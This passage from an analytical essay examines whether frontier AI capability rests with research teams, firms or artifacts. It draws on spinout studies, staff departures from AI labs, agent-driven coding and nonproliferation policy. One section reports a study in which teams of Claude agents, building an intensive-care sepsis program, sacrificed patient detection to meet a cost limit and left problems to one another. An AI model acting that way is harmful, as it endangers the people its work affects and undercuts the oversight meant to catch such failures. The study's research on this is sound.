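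In a 2010 paper, the economist Steven Klepper compared the origins of American semiconductor makers with those of the early carmakers around Detroit. In both industries, he found that leading firms produced more spinouts than weaker firms did, and that their spinouts performed better. Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues (2004) similarly found that spinouts among computer disk drive makers from 1977 to 1997 were more likely to survive if their parent had strong technical and market know-how when the founders left. But parents strong in both had fewer spinouts than parents strong in only one, perhaps because their staff had less reason to leave.

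### Why inheritance and selection look alike

Agarwal and colleagues interpret their result as inheritance, meaning that founders use what they learned at the parent firm in the new one. The result could also reflect what economists call selection, since strong firms recruit the ablest people, who might have founded good companies after working anywhere.

The performance of spinouts alone can't show whether a strong parent firm taught the founders more or hired more able people. In an invented example, a spinout's performance is its founders' natural ability plus what they learned from the parent. If a strong firm hires people with an ability of 8, a weak firm hires people with an ability of 5, and neither teaches them anything, the strong firm's spinouts will score 3 points higher. They will also score 3 points higher if both firms hire people with an ability of 5 and only the strong firm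 teaches them something, worth 3 points. Measuring the founders' ability before they joined the parent would help, but most of their track record usually dates from their time there.

The timing in the disk drive study helps a little. If a company's spinouts do better after its know-how improves, learning is a plausible reason. But an improving company also attracts better recruits. Its employees also give up more by leaving, so they may leave only when they have an unusually good idea.

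A further problem is that investors give more money to people from famous firms, so a spinout can benefit from its parent's reputation without inheriting any know-how. This matters more in AI than it did for disk drives, because a lab's performance depends so much on how many chips it can afford.

### Startups that lose an early employee

Spinouts often lose some of their first employees, and that loss is easier to study than the spinout's success. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) used US Census records on startups founded between 1990 and 2015. It compared about 25,000 startups in which a member of the first-year team died young with closely matched startups that had no such death. It counted the three highest-paid people present from the start as founders, and everyone else employed in the first year as early joiners.

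Choi and colleagues found that the death of an early joiner cut a startup's revenue and employment by about 6 percent each, and the gap was still there ten years later. A founder's death had a larger effect and reduced the startup's chances of survival more. When someone hired in the second year died, the startup recovered within two or three years. They conclude that the first-year team holds much of a young company's know-how and working habits, and that replacements can't fully restore them.

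This supports the team view, because losing a first-year employee whose previous earnings were only average for the company also did significant harm. But the sample covers American startups in general, few of which resemble an AI lab with billions of dollars. Early joiners also mattered relatively more in small teams. And a researcher who resigns, unlike one who dies, often takes their knowledge to a competitor.

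### The AI labs side by side

Eight AI groups have begun since 2021 as spinouts or mass hires large enough to compare.

| Group | Began | Core staff came from | Early money | First general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | early 2021 | One group at OpenAI | $124 million, then $580 million | March 2023 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Meta's Paris lab and DeepMind | €105 million | September 2023 |
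| xAI | July 2023 | Individuals from several labs | $6 billion in its first large round | November 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Two people from OpenAI and an investor | $1 billion, then $2 billion | None, by design |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mostly OpenAI | $2 billion | July 2026 |
| Meta's superintelligence lab | mid-2025 | Individuals and small groups, mostly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Meta's own budget | April 2026 |
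| Ineffable Intelligence | January 2026 | David Silver, later joined by former colleagues | $1.1 billion | None yet |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Four Google veterans | $1.2 billion | None yet |

The dates in the last column are a poor guide to who did best, because the models differ so much in size and ambition. Mistral released a model in five months, but it was small. Anthropic took more than two years, partly because it held back a model it had finished in 2022.

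Safe Superintelligence is the hardest spinout to judge because nobody outside the company can say how good its research is. Ilya Sutskever founded it after leaving OpenAI, with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, an investor. They planned to release no product before they had built a safe superintelligence. By 2025 investors had valued the company at $32 billion although it had shipped nothing, according to Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*. Gross, its chief executive, left for Meta that summer.

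### Two groups that moved together

Anthropic is the clearest case of a working group that left together. Roughly a dozen people left OpenAI around the start of 2021 to found it, partly because of disagreements over safety. Six of them had co-written the GPT-3 paper: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Ben Mann. Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish had also worked on OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which found that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as the model, its data and its compute grow. Kaplan and McCandlish had trained as theoretical physicists, so they must have learned much of what they knew about large models on the job, and in their case at least, that experience seems to have mattered.

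Anthropic released its first model, Claude, in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. Anthropic caught up a year later with Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the usual benchmarks. By then Google and Amazon had committed billions of dollars to the company and given it access to their chips. A group with some of the best possible experience therefore took about three years to build a leading model, and it needed much larger firms' money and chips to do so.

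Mistral made early progress much faster. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Llama, the open-weight model that Meta released in February 2023. They left to found Mistral with Arthur Mensch of DeepMind, and by September the company had released a model with 7 billion parameters that outperformed a Meta model nearly twice as large. The founders had first-hand knowledge of a recent training recipe and did not need many chips to improve on it at that scale. Mistral then raised far more money, but it never had as much compute as the leaders and has not led the field.

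By spring 2025 most of the 14 researchers credited on the first Llama paper had left Meta, at least five of them for Mistral. Llama 4, released that April, disappointed many users, and Meta responded by trying to hire a new team. The departures may have contributed to Llama 4's poor reception, but Meta still employed many capable researchers and had far more chips than Mistral.

### Meta's superintelligence lab

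In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for almost half of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then used very large pay offers to recruit researchers from competitors. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, an automated compilation of press reports, lists 50 moves between seven leading labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 26 were to Meta, including 14 from OpenAI and 10 from Google DeepMind.

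Meta had assembled a group of individuals and parts of teams. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, for example, had worked together at Google and moved together to OpenAI and then to Meta. Of the 325 possible pairs in the group of 26, 136 (42 percent) came from the same lab, either OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though this figure doesn't measure how many pairs had worked closely.

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, after Meta had spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three upgrades followed, and by 2 September a preview of Muse Spark 1.3 for Meta's partners trailed only two Anthropic models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark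 1.3* (2026). The version on general sale scored one point lower, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Muse Spark version | Month in 2026 | Score on the same index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | July | 53 |
| 1.2 | August | 57 |
| 1.3, on general sale | September | 61 |

Meta's lab took about nine months to get close to the leaders and fourteen to draw roughly level with OpenAI. This is strong evidence against the claim that only an established team can build a frontier model. But Meta already had data centres, a large engineering staff and years of experience with Llama, and it could spend far more on equipment than any startup. Many of its recruits had also worked on recent frontier models elsewhere. The case shows that a company can buy enough general know-how to replace a team, at least if it already owns the chips.

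Some of the recruits soon left. According to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025), Meta confirmed in August 2025 that Ethan Knight had left TBD Lab, the lab's small core group, within weeks of joining, and that two others had left the wider organisation. The Financial Times reported that Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, threatened to return to OpenAI before Meta named him chief scientist of the lab. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI organisation but spared TBD Lab.

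Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid recruits, left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched a new family of open models and an assistant under the Muse name. If he waited until the work was finished, the effect of his departure will show only in later models. The early departures are more informative, because the lab went on to produce four competitive models without them.

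### xAI without half its founders

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with eleven co-founders, most of them from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Some had worked together before, but they had not come from a single team. Their first model, Grok-1, was ready in November and performed about as well as GPT-3.5, which was then a year old.

xAI's great advantage was fast construction. In 2024 it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a Memphis data centre in 122 days, and it soon doubled the number. xAI trained Grok 3 there, and an early version took first place on a public ranking of chatbots in February 2025, 19 months after Musk announced the company. Anthropic took about twice as long to reach first place, although it started when there was less published work to learn from.

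By February 2026, at least six of Musk's eleven co-founders at xAI had left. Seven months later, Grok 4.6 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on Artificial Analysis's index. The founders' early work may still have contributed to this result, but seven months is enough time for a good deal of new training. xAI's record therefore fits the view that a firm with enough chips can replace its founders. xAI kept adding both staff and chips, so it's less clear which was responsible.

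### What Thinking Machines Lab lost

Thinking Machines Lab looked much more like Anthropic at the start. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in late 2024 and took 20 colleagues with her, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. The company launched in February 2025 with 42 founding staff. Its six co-founders were Murati, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch, all formerly of OpenAI. Schulman had also spent a few months at Anthropic.

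On Murati's team, Schulman and Zoph had led work on post-training, and Weng had built up OpenAI's safety systems group. Tulloch knew more than they did about large-scale training. Anthropic's founders included the people who had trained GPT-3 and worked out how such models scale. If whole working groups matter more than headcount, Murati's team may have been less equipped for pretraining than Anthropic's founders were.

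Four of Thinking Machines' six co-founders had left by late July 2026. Tulloch went to Meta in autumn 2025. Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January, and five employees left that week, four of them for OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) called it a cutthroat struggle for AI talent. Weng left on 28 July, saying that months of stress and illness had taken her beyond what her health could sustain. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed her return the next day. She wanted a job with clearer limits than a co-founder's, and OpenAI gave her a research team to lead.

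By May 2026, 13 of the 42 founding staff had left, according to Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026). Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site, repeated that count at the end of July, but Weng had left since May, so the total must have been at least 14 unless somebody had returned. Of the 13, OpenAI had hired five and xAI one. Meta had hired the other seven, a sixth of the founding staff, one by one, after considering buying the whole company in 2025, according to The Verge.

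The loss looks larger if relationships matter. The departure of less than a third of the 42 people split up 424 of their 861 pairs, or nearly half. The 29 who remained in May formed 406 pairs, and the seven at Meta and five at OpenAI formed another 31 that could in principle still work together. Most of the split pairs had probably never worked closely, but the same arithmetic applies to those that had.

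Staff left for reasons that had little to do with how well the team worked. Founding staff received their first block of shares after a year, as is usual at startups, so from early 2026 they could leave without forfeiting it. Competitors offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. One person who left told Business Insider that the offer was impossible to turn down. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, researchers also cited access to computing power and the freedom to choose their own approach. A team with a lot of shared experience can still break up when each member has a better offer.

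### What the company built anyway

Thinking Machines kept hiring, and by May it had more than 150 staff, over four times as many as when it launched. Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, had joined from Meta and become chief technology officer, and Kenny Yu had joined from TBD Lab.

If Choi and colleagues' 6 percent loss applied to each of the 13 founding staff who left, and the losses compounded, the company would end up about 55 percent smaller than if they had all stayed. That number isn't a credible estimate for an AI lab, because the company was growing quickly and many of its first employees were better paid and easier to replace with other experts than those at an ordinary startup. But the calculation does show why growth alone can't prove that the departures did no damage, since nobody knows how large the company would be if everyone had stayed.

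Thinking Machines' first product was Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing models. In May it previewed a model that could listen, speak and handle interruptions in real time. In July, 17 months after the launch, it released Inkling, its first general-purpose model, and let anyone download the weights. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a large model cheaper to run. The company acknowledged that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" in a passage that Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted on his blog.

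Inkling also drew on published work from China. According to Dong on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the Financial Times reported that the model's design drew on DeepSeek-V3. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) adds that the final stage of training used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Neither report contradicts Thinking Machines' statement that it trained the model from scratch. But people who had helped to build ChatGPT found it worthwhile to use what DeepSeek and Moonshot had released. That is better evidence for the artifact view than most of the evidence from Chinese labs, because this team already had plenty of tacit knowledge.

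Thinking Machines Lab released a smaller version on 30 July (*Inkling-Small Model Card*, 2026). The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that it has less than a third of the parameters and scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 41 for the full model. No open model of its size or smaller scored higher. The company is evidently good at making efficient models, even after losing so many founding staff, though some of those who left, including Weng, would have contributed to both releases.

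Investors' opinions of Thinking Machines Lab changed several times. The company raised nearly $2 billion in mid-2025 at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). In January 2026 it was seeking money at a $50 billion valuation when the departures made investors uneasy, and those talks failed. Nvidia later agreed to a multiyear partnership and made a "significant investment", according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Reveals Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*. In September, Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026) relayed a report that the company was discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia.

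According to Statsenko in the Russian business publication RB.RU, Thinking Machines Lab was seeking $5 billion by early November, at a valuation of $40 billion before the investment. According to a machine-written bulletin from the Chinese site DoNews, on 5 November the company presented Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, about twice as many as the first small model, and promised to publish the weights the following week. After Weng left, Murati and Schulman were the only original co-founders still there.

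The company's valuation was four times higher after most of its co-founders had left, which suggests that investors valued more than the original team. But valuations of AI companies generally rose over the same period, and a chip supplier has its own reasons to finance a customer. The price was also lower than the $50 billion under discussion in January, before most of the departures were public. Investors seem to have considered the losses serious but not fatal to the company.

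### Co-founders hired later, and co-founders with a long history

The word "cofounder" is now used loosely. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. By April 2026 it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026) reported that it added six "cofounders" in September. Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh came from Google DeepMind. Alexandre Laterre had run research at InstaDeep, another London AI company, and Heather Gorham had been a partner at a venture capital firm that invested early in Ineffable.

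Ineffable partly reunites an old team, since Apps, Czarnecki and Oh worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for playing StarCraft II. Oh led AlphaStar's reinforcement learning and will do the same job at Ineffable. Their shared experience is seven years old, though, and Jaravel and colleagues' measure of time together can't be used to tell how quickly such experience fades. Ineffable also has a narrower aim than most labs, because it intends to reach superintelligence mainly through reinforcement learning. Its leaders know that method best, so their old collaboration may be more useful than it would be at a general lab.

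Discovery Loop's founders have worked together longer than any other group here. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat began collaborating in the 1990s at neighbouring laboratories of the computer maker DEC, before either joined Google, as Kumar (2026) recounts in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*. Other companies later imitated the software they built at Google. Quoc Le was a founding member of Google Brain, and he and Oriol Vinyals had both written papers with Dean.

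The four left Google together and on good terms. They want to automate the research cycle of designing an experiment, running it and deciding what to try next. Their company has no model yet, but among the new labs it will be the best test of the team view, because a group with decades of shared experience moved together and had money from the start. Many of its 43 staff were not part of the old group, though, so even here only a few people have that shared experience.

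### Who stayed

The founders of these groups stayed for very different lengths of time. The seven people usually named as Anthropic's co-founders were all still there in 2025, more than four years after leaving OpenAI. Half of Musk's co-founders at xAI left in under three years, and two thirds of Thinking Machines' co-founders left within a year and a half. Safe Superintelligence's chief executive left after a year.

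Shared conviction probably helped keep Anthropic's team together. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over a disagreement about how to develop AI, and a shared belief of that kind gives people a reason to refuse a better-paid job. Amodei has voiced concern that newer recruits might be joining for the money, according to a source who spoke to Axios. But success also makes people stay. Anthropic's shares became extremely valuable and its founders had plenty of chips, so they had less to gain by leaving than the staff of a smaller lab did. The link between staying together and doing well could therefore run in either direction, as it could for cohesion and performance in general.

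The comparison with xAI also weakens the case that retention explains a lab's success. xAI lost half its founders, but in September 2026 it had a model near the top of the index, as did a lab that had kept all of its founders. Retention may matter more for a lab with little money, which can't outbid others for replacements. Thinking Machines would then be the informative case, and its results are mixed. It produced efficient models but none that matched the leaders, though it had never promised one by that date.

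Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) argued that investors should write stricter terms to keep founders in place. One compensation consultant told Business Insider that some in the field would prefer staff to wait five years instead of one for their first shares. Such terms would make breaking up a team more expensive, so how long a team stays together would be an even worse measure of how much its members value working together.

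### What eight cases can't settle

The main difficulty is that the groups that moved together were not the ones with the most chips. The comparison below leaves out the three labs that had released no model.

| | Short of chips at the start | Rich in chips from early on |
|---|---|---|
| Moved largely as a group | Anthropic, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab | None |
| Assembled from several labs | None | xAI, Meta |

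Two of the four cells are empty. Comparing Meta with Thinking Machines can't separate the effect of moving together from the effect of compute, because the two companies differ in both. Thinking Machines' first funding round of $2 billion equaled about five days of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Anthropic comes nearest to filling the top-right cell, because its group was still intact when Google and Amazon supplied it with chips. It caught up with OpenAI soon afterwards, which is consistent with team and compute each raising the other's value, but this is a single case.

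The bottom-left cell would hold groups of strangers without much money. Such groups surely exist, but investors rarely finance them and journalists rarely cover them. Chips may become easier to get. In early December AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* carried a report from The Information that chip rental prices were falling, which would help labs that don't own data centres.

Start date is another confound. Anthropic took three years to catch up with the leading labs, xAI less than two and Meta about one. Besides having more money, the later groups could read more papers and hire more people who had already trained a large model. If published know-how helps every group catch up faster, one that started in 2025 will look better than an equally good one that started in 2021.

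Famous founders also attract money for chips. Investors gave Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Ineffable and Discovery Loop at least $1 billion each before any of them had released a general-purpose model. Founders earn their reputations mostly at strong labs, so spinouts of strong labs could do better entirely because they raise more money. If these four labs do well, they will resemble Klepper's spinouts of leading firms whether or not their founders inherited anything useful from their former labs.

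Failures are easier to miss, partly because a larger company often hires the staff before a startup runs out of money. David Luan, formerly of OpenAI and Google, founded Adept in 2022 with Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who had co-written the Transformer paper. Vaswani and Parmar left within a year to start another company, and in 2024 Amazon hired Luan and much of his staff and licensed the technology. Character.AI stopped trying to build frontier models when Google rehired Noam Shazeer that August, and Inflection had already lost most of its staff to Microsoft. All three startups had experienced founders and hundreds of millions of dollars in funding.

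Suppose 20 groups leave large labs and five of them build competitive models. If people remember all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, the success rate appears to be 63 percent (five of eight) when it is 25 percent (five of 20). The same problem affects counts of people who move. Keenable's 50 moves are ones that reporters covered, so they would not include a small group that changed labs quietly and achieved nothing.

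## Whether human teams still matter when AI does much of the research

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, people wrote the code and ran the experiments at every lab. Labs now hand much of that work to AI agents, programs that can write and run code for hours with little supervision. A team's move in 2021 may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if a team moved in 2027.

An engineer who debugs a training run keeps much of the lesson in memory, while an agent leaves behind its code, commands, results and usually some record of its reasoning. If agents do most of the work, a lab's know-how may pass from its people into its models, its logs and the compute that runs the agents, all of which the lab keeps when researchers leave. Whether teams still matter then depends on the value of the remaining human work, which is mostly choosing what to try, judging the results and agreeing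 when to commit chips to a large run.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program for running and testing JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by himself in a year. In May 2026 he moved all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The AI work cost about $165,000 at list prices, less than half of what Epoch AI says an early-career researcher at Anthropic earns in a year.

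Much of the job was putting Sumner's knowledge in writing. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the old code should map onto the new language, and Claude wrote up the answers as a guide for the other agents. For each file, one agent translated the code and two others checked it for faults. When the agents went wrong, Sumner usually changed their instructions instead of the code. Minutes into the full run, for example, some agents were undoing others' work, so he added a rule about which commands they could use, which stopped the problem.

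The agents also had a very good way to check their work. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and they ran unchanged on the new code because they are written in a third language. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, which Bun's developers have since fixed.

This is strong evidence that one person can now do what used to take a team, at least on a task where success is easy to check. But Sumner knew the program better than anyone, and he kept the old design, so nobody had to decide what to build. He also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used one of its models before it was released.

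GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size, 800,000 lines, "wasn't affordable before agents". The work involved a team, although headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), it took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with human review. If all the code went through those batches, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which is too much for reviewers to have read closely, so they must have relied heavily on automated tests.

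Part of building a frontier model resembles these rewrites. For example, engineers can check new code that moves data between chips against the old code and measure whether it is faster. But a lab cannot use a set of tests to determine which change to a model's design will still help at a hundred times the scale.

### What the labs report

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor. By September it was saying that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI's figure of more than three days of agent research for each human day is from the same month.

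Companies have reasons to exaggerate such figures, and their staff may misjudge how much AI helps them. In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately (METR, 2026).

METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4 times. METR saw no obvious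 bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. If Anthropic is right, much valuable know-how already exists in a form that a rival could use without hiring anyone.

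Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The dates are uncertain because the extrapolation relies on one company's own measure, but they give an idea of how soon whether human teams still matter could become an urgent question.

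Some researchers told Axios they worry that their expertise may not command a premium for long, because AI may take over more of the work of improving models. Lilian Weng's new job at OpenAI is to work on that kind of automation. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a team collected most of the value it helped to create only while nobody could replace it. A lab that can run thousands of competent agents has more substitutes for a team than a lab that must hire people.

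Labs also keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so researchers who leave lose the help of those models as well as the lab's chips. But agents make it much easier to rebuild what a departing team leaves behind. Discovery Loop had its own version of Google-style internal software within days of launching. Automation therefore makes a firm's codebase less of a reason for researchers to stay, but makes its greater compute and better models more of one.

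### Cheap code and scarce judgement

People who think teams will matter more point out that faster coding doesn't speed up everything else. Suppose researchers spent half their time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them. If every unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double their output, because it would only double the time they have for other work.

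Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so the two kinds of work can't be tied together that tightly unless much of the extra code is useless. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what the figure implies, in an analysis that METR (2026) published in July. It depends on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If agents make coding *g* times faster, other work gets no faster, and researchers divide their time as well as they can, their code output grows by a factor of

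*2g^σ / (1 + g^(σ − 1))*

Setting this equal to 8 gives very different pictures for different values of *σ*.

| | *σ* = 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | *σ* = 2 (code is a good substitute) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in coding | 23 times | 4.8 times |
| Time spent on other work | 83% | 17% |
| Research output per person | 2.7 times | 2.9 times |

The eightfold rise in code could therefore mean that researchers now spend nearly all their time on judgement, or that they spend nearly all of it directing coding agents. Kwa thinks the poor-substitute case is plausible but notes that others at METR disagree. If that case holds, human judgement is the scarce input, and a lab that loses the researchers with the best judgement loses more than it would have in 2021.

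Gains in output per person also overstate how much AI progress speeds up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated in April that making staff work four times faster would make progress only 1.75 times faster. Chips are probably the main reason, because a lab with more ideas still has the same number of chips to test them on. That makes choosing well among ideas even more important.

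Good judgement might belong to individuals rather than teams. If one researcher has an unusually good sense of which ideas will work at scale, a lab needs that person, not their colleagues. The team matters only if several people have to pool what they know, or trust one another enough to commit a month of computing time to an uncertain result. Smaller teams would also be easier to move. A company that tries to hire away a group of 40 rarely gets everyone, but five people who direct AI agents can leave together.

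### Twelve researchers and 100 minutes

In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (2026), Anush Sankaran and Arijit Banerjee of Microsoft put 12 applied AI researchers into three teams of four and gave them 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper on how to track a research idea as it evolves and find the gaps in it. The teams could use Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded each use of AI and whether the team accepted, changed or rejected the result.

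All three teams reported that AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it, which Sankaran and Banerjee call a "consumption bottleneck". The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result outright and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Two teams admitted they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and one stopped using AI to design its experiment.

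Researchers also worked in private sessions that their teammates couldn't see. Claude drafted one team's summary of its hypothesis with so many unexplained acronyms that other members struggled to follow it. When the organisers asked what they would change, the teams wanted to go through the stages together instead of working in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

If this is typical, AI could prevent team-specific capital from forming. Colleagues learn who knows what by asking one another questions and watching one another work, and they have fewer chances to learn this when they ask Claude instead.

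The study is weak evidence for any of this. It had no teams working without AI, so the deadline may have caused the bottleneck. The observers logged only eleven uses per team in 100 minutes, so they probably missed many, and they may have left entries blank only because they were too busy to write. According to the paper's subtitle, the research "didn't" work, but nobody scored its quality. An automated pipeline produced a complete draft on the same problem without human help, and nobody scored that either. The study also didn't compare established teams with new ones, so it can't show whether familiarity helps people judge AI's output faster.

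Other results are less favourable to teams. Sankaran and Banerjee cite an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI did as well on innovation tasks as teams without it. That comparison alone doesn't show that one person with AI can match a team with AI.

### Whether teams of agents have cohesion

If agents replace some of a lab's staff, they also have to work together. Copies of one model start with identical skills, so replacing one with another loses only what is in its working memory. They share a goal, and competitors can't hire them away with higher pay. By those measures, a team of agents is as cohesive as a team could be, but that doesn't guarantee that the agents will take care of the shared result.

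*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95 percent of cases meant treating 27 of the 100 patients, which already brought the average to $1,445. The task tested how far the agents would sacrifice patients to save money.

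Teams of agents using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was around 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a better team member.

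Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave problems to someone else. A manager agent had divided the sepsis program into eight parts, and the agents kept to their own parts. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it if they noticed. The researchers tried several remedies and estimated how much of each one's effect came from changes in those three behaviours.

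| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with one agent | 24 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 12.5, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Name a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Write a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Do both | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the coding agents and was allowed to change any part of the program. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and the document seems to have helped by making every agent more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Reviewers caught serious bugs in the Bun rewrite, perhaps because they were checking a translation for faults, while the sepsis teams had to weigh two goals against each other.

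The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. The researchers did not control which agents tested or fixed the program, so the percentages in the last column can't prove what caused the gap. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models, and the study measured safety, not research quality.

People can at least write down what makes an agent team work. The researchers released software called magelab, in which a single file specifies each agent's role, tools, first tasks and lines of communication. Anyone can copy that file and the safety document in seconds. Human teams need years to build up what Jaravel and colleagues measured in pairs of inventors, and a pair loses it when one of them dies. The equivalent for agents is a file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run.

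### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a lab that automates much of its research, then loses its senior team all at once and starts a new model. The team's next lab would be just as informative. Google and Discovery Loop come closest to such a pair, although Google lost only a few of its many researchers.

| | The old lab keeps its pace | The old lab slows down |
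|---|---|---|
| The new lab catches up | Know-how is widely available, and chips set the pace | The team carried the capability |
| The new lab falls short | The firm's models, logs and chips carried it | Team and firm needed each other |

If the old lab fell a month or two behind over a year, outsiders couldn't distinguish that from a late release. They would learn much only if the lab slowed down a lot or clearly kept up with its competitors for a year or more.

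A lab could learn more from an experiment that doesn't require anyone to leave. It could divide some of its chips among experiments chosen by agents with access to all its logs, by senior researchers working separately, and by the same researchers deciding together. It could then count how many of each group's choices improved the next model. If the agents' choices did as well as the researchers', human judgement would no longer be scarce. If the researchers did better together than apart, the difference would be the value of the team.

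## What the answer means for nonproliferation

Long before any lab runs such an experiment, governments have to decide how to keep frontier AI from spreading. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means stopping a dangerous technology from reaching more countries or groups. What a government should guard depends on whether it thinks research teams, firms or models carry the capability.

If artifacts such as weights, code and logs carry the capability, the main threat is theft, and labs need to secure them. If firms carry it, a rival could steal the files and hire some of the staff but still fall short without a large data centre, so chips matter most. If teams carry it, a government has to track which researchers leave or give them a reason to stay.

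| Where capability sits | What to guard | Nuclear precedent | AI measure |
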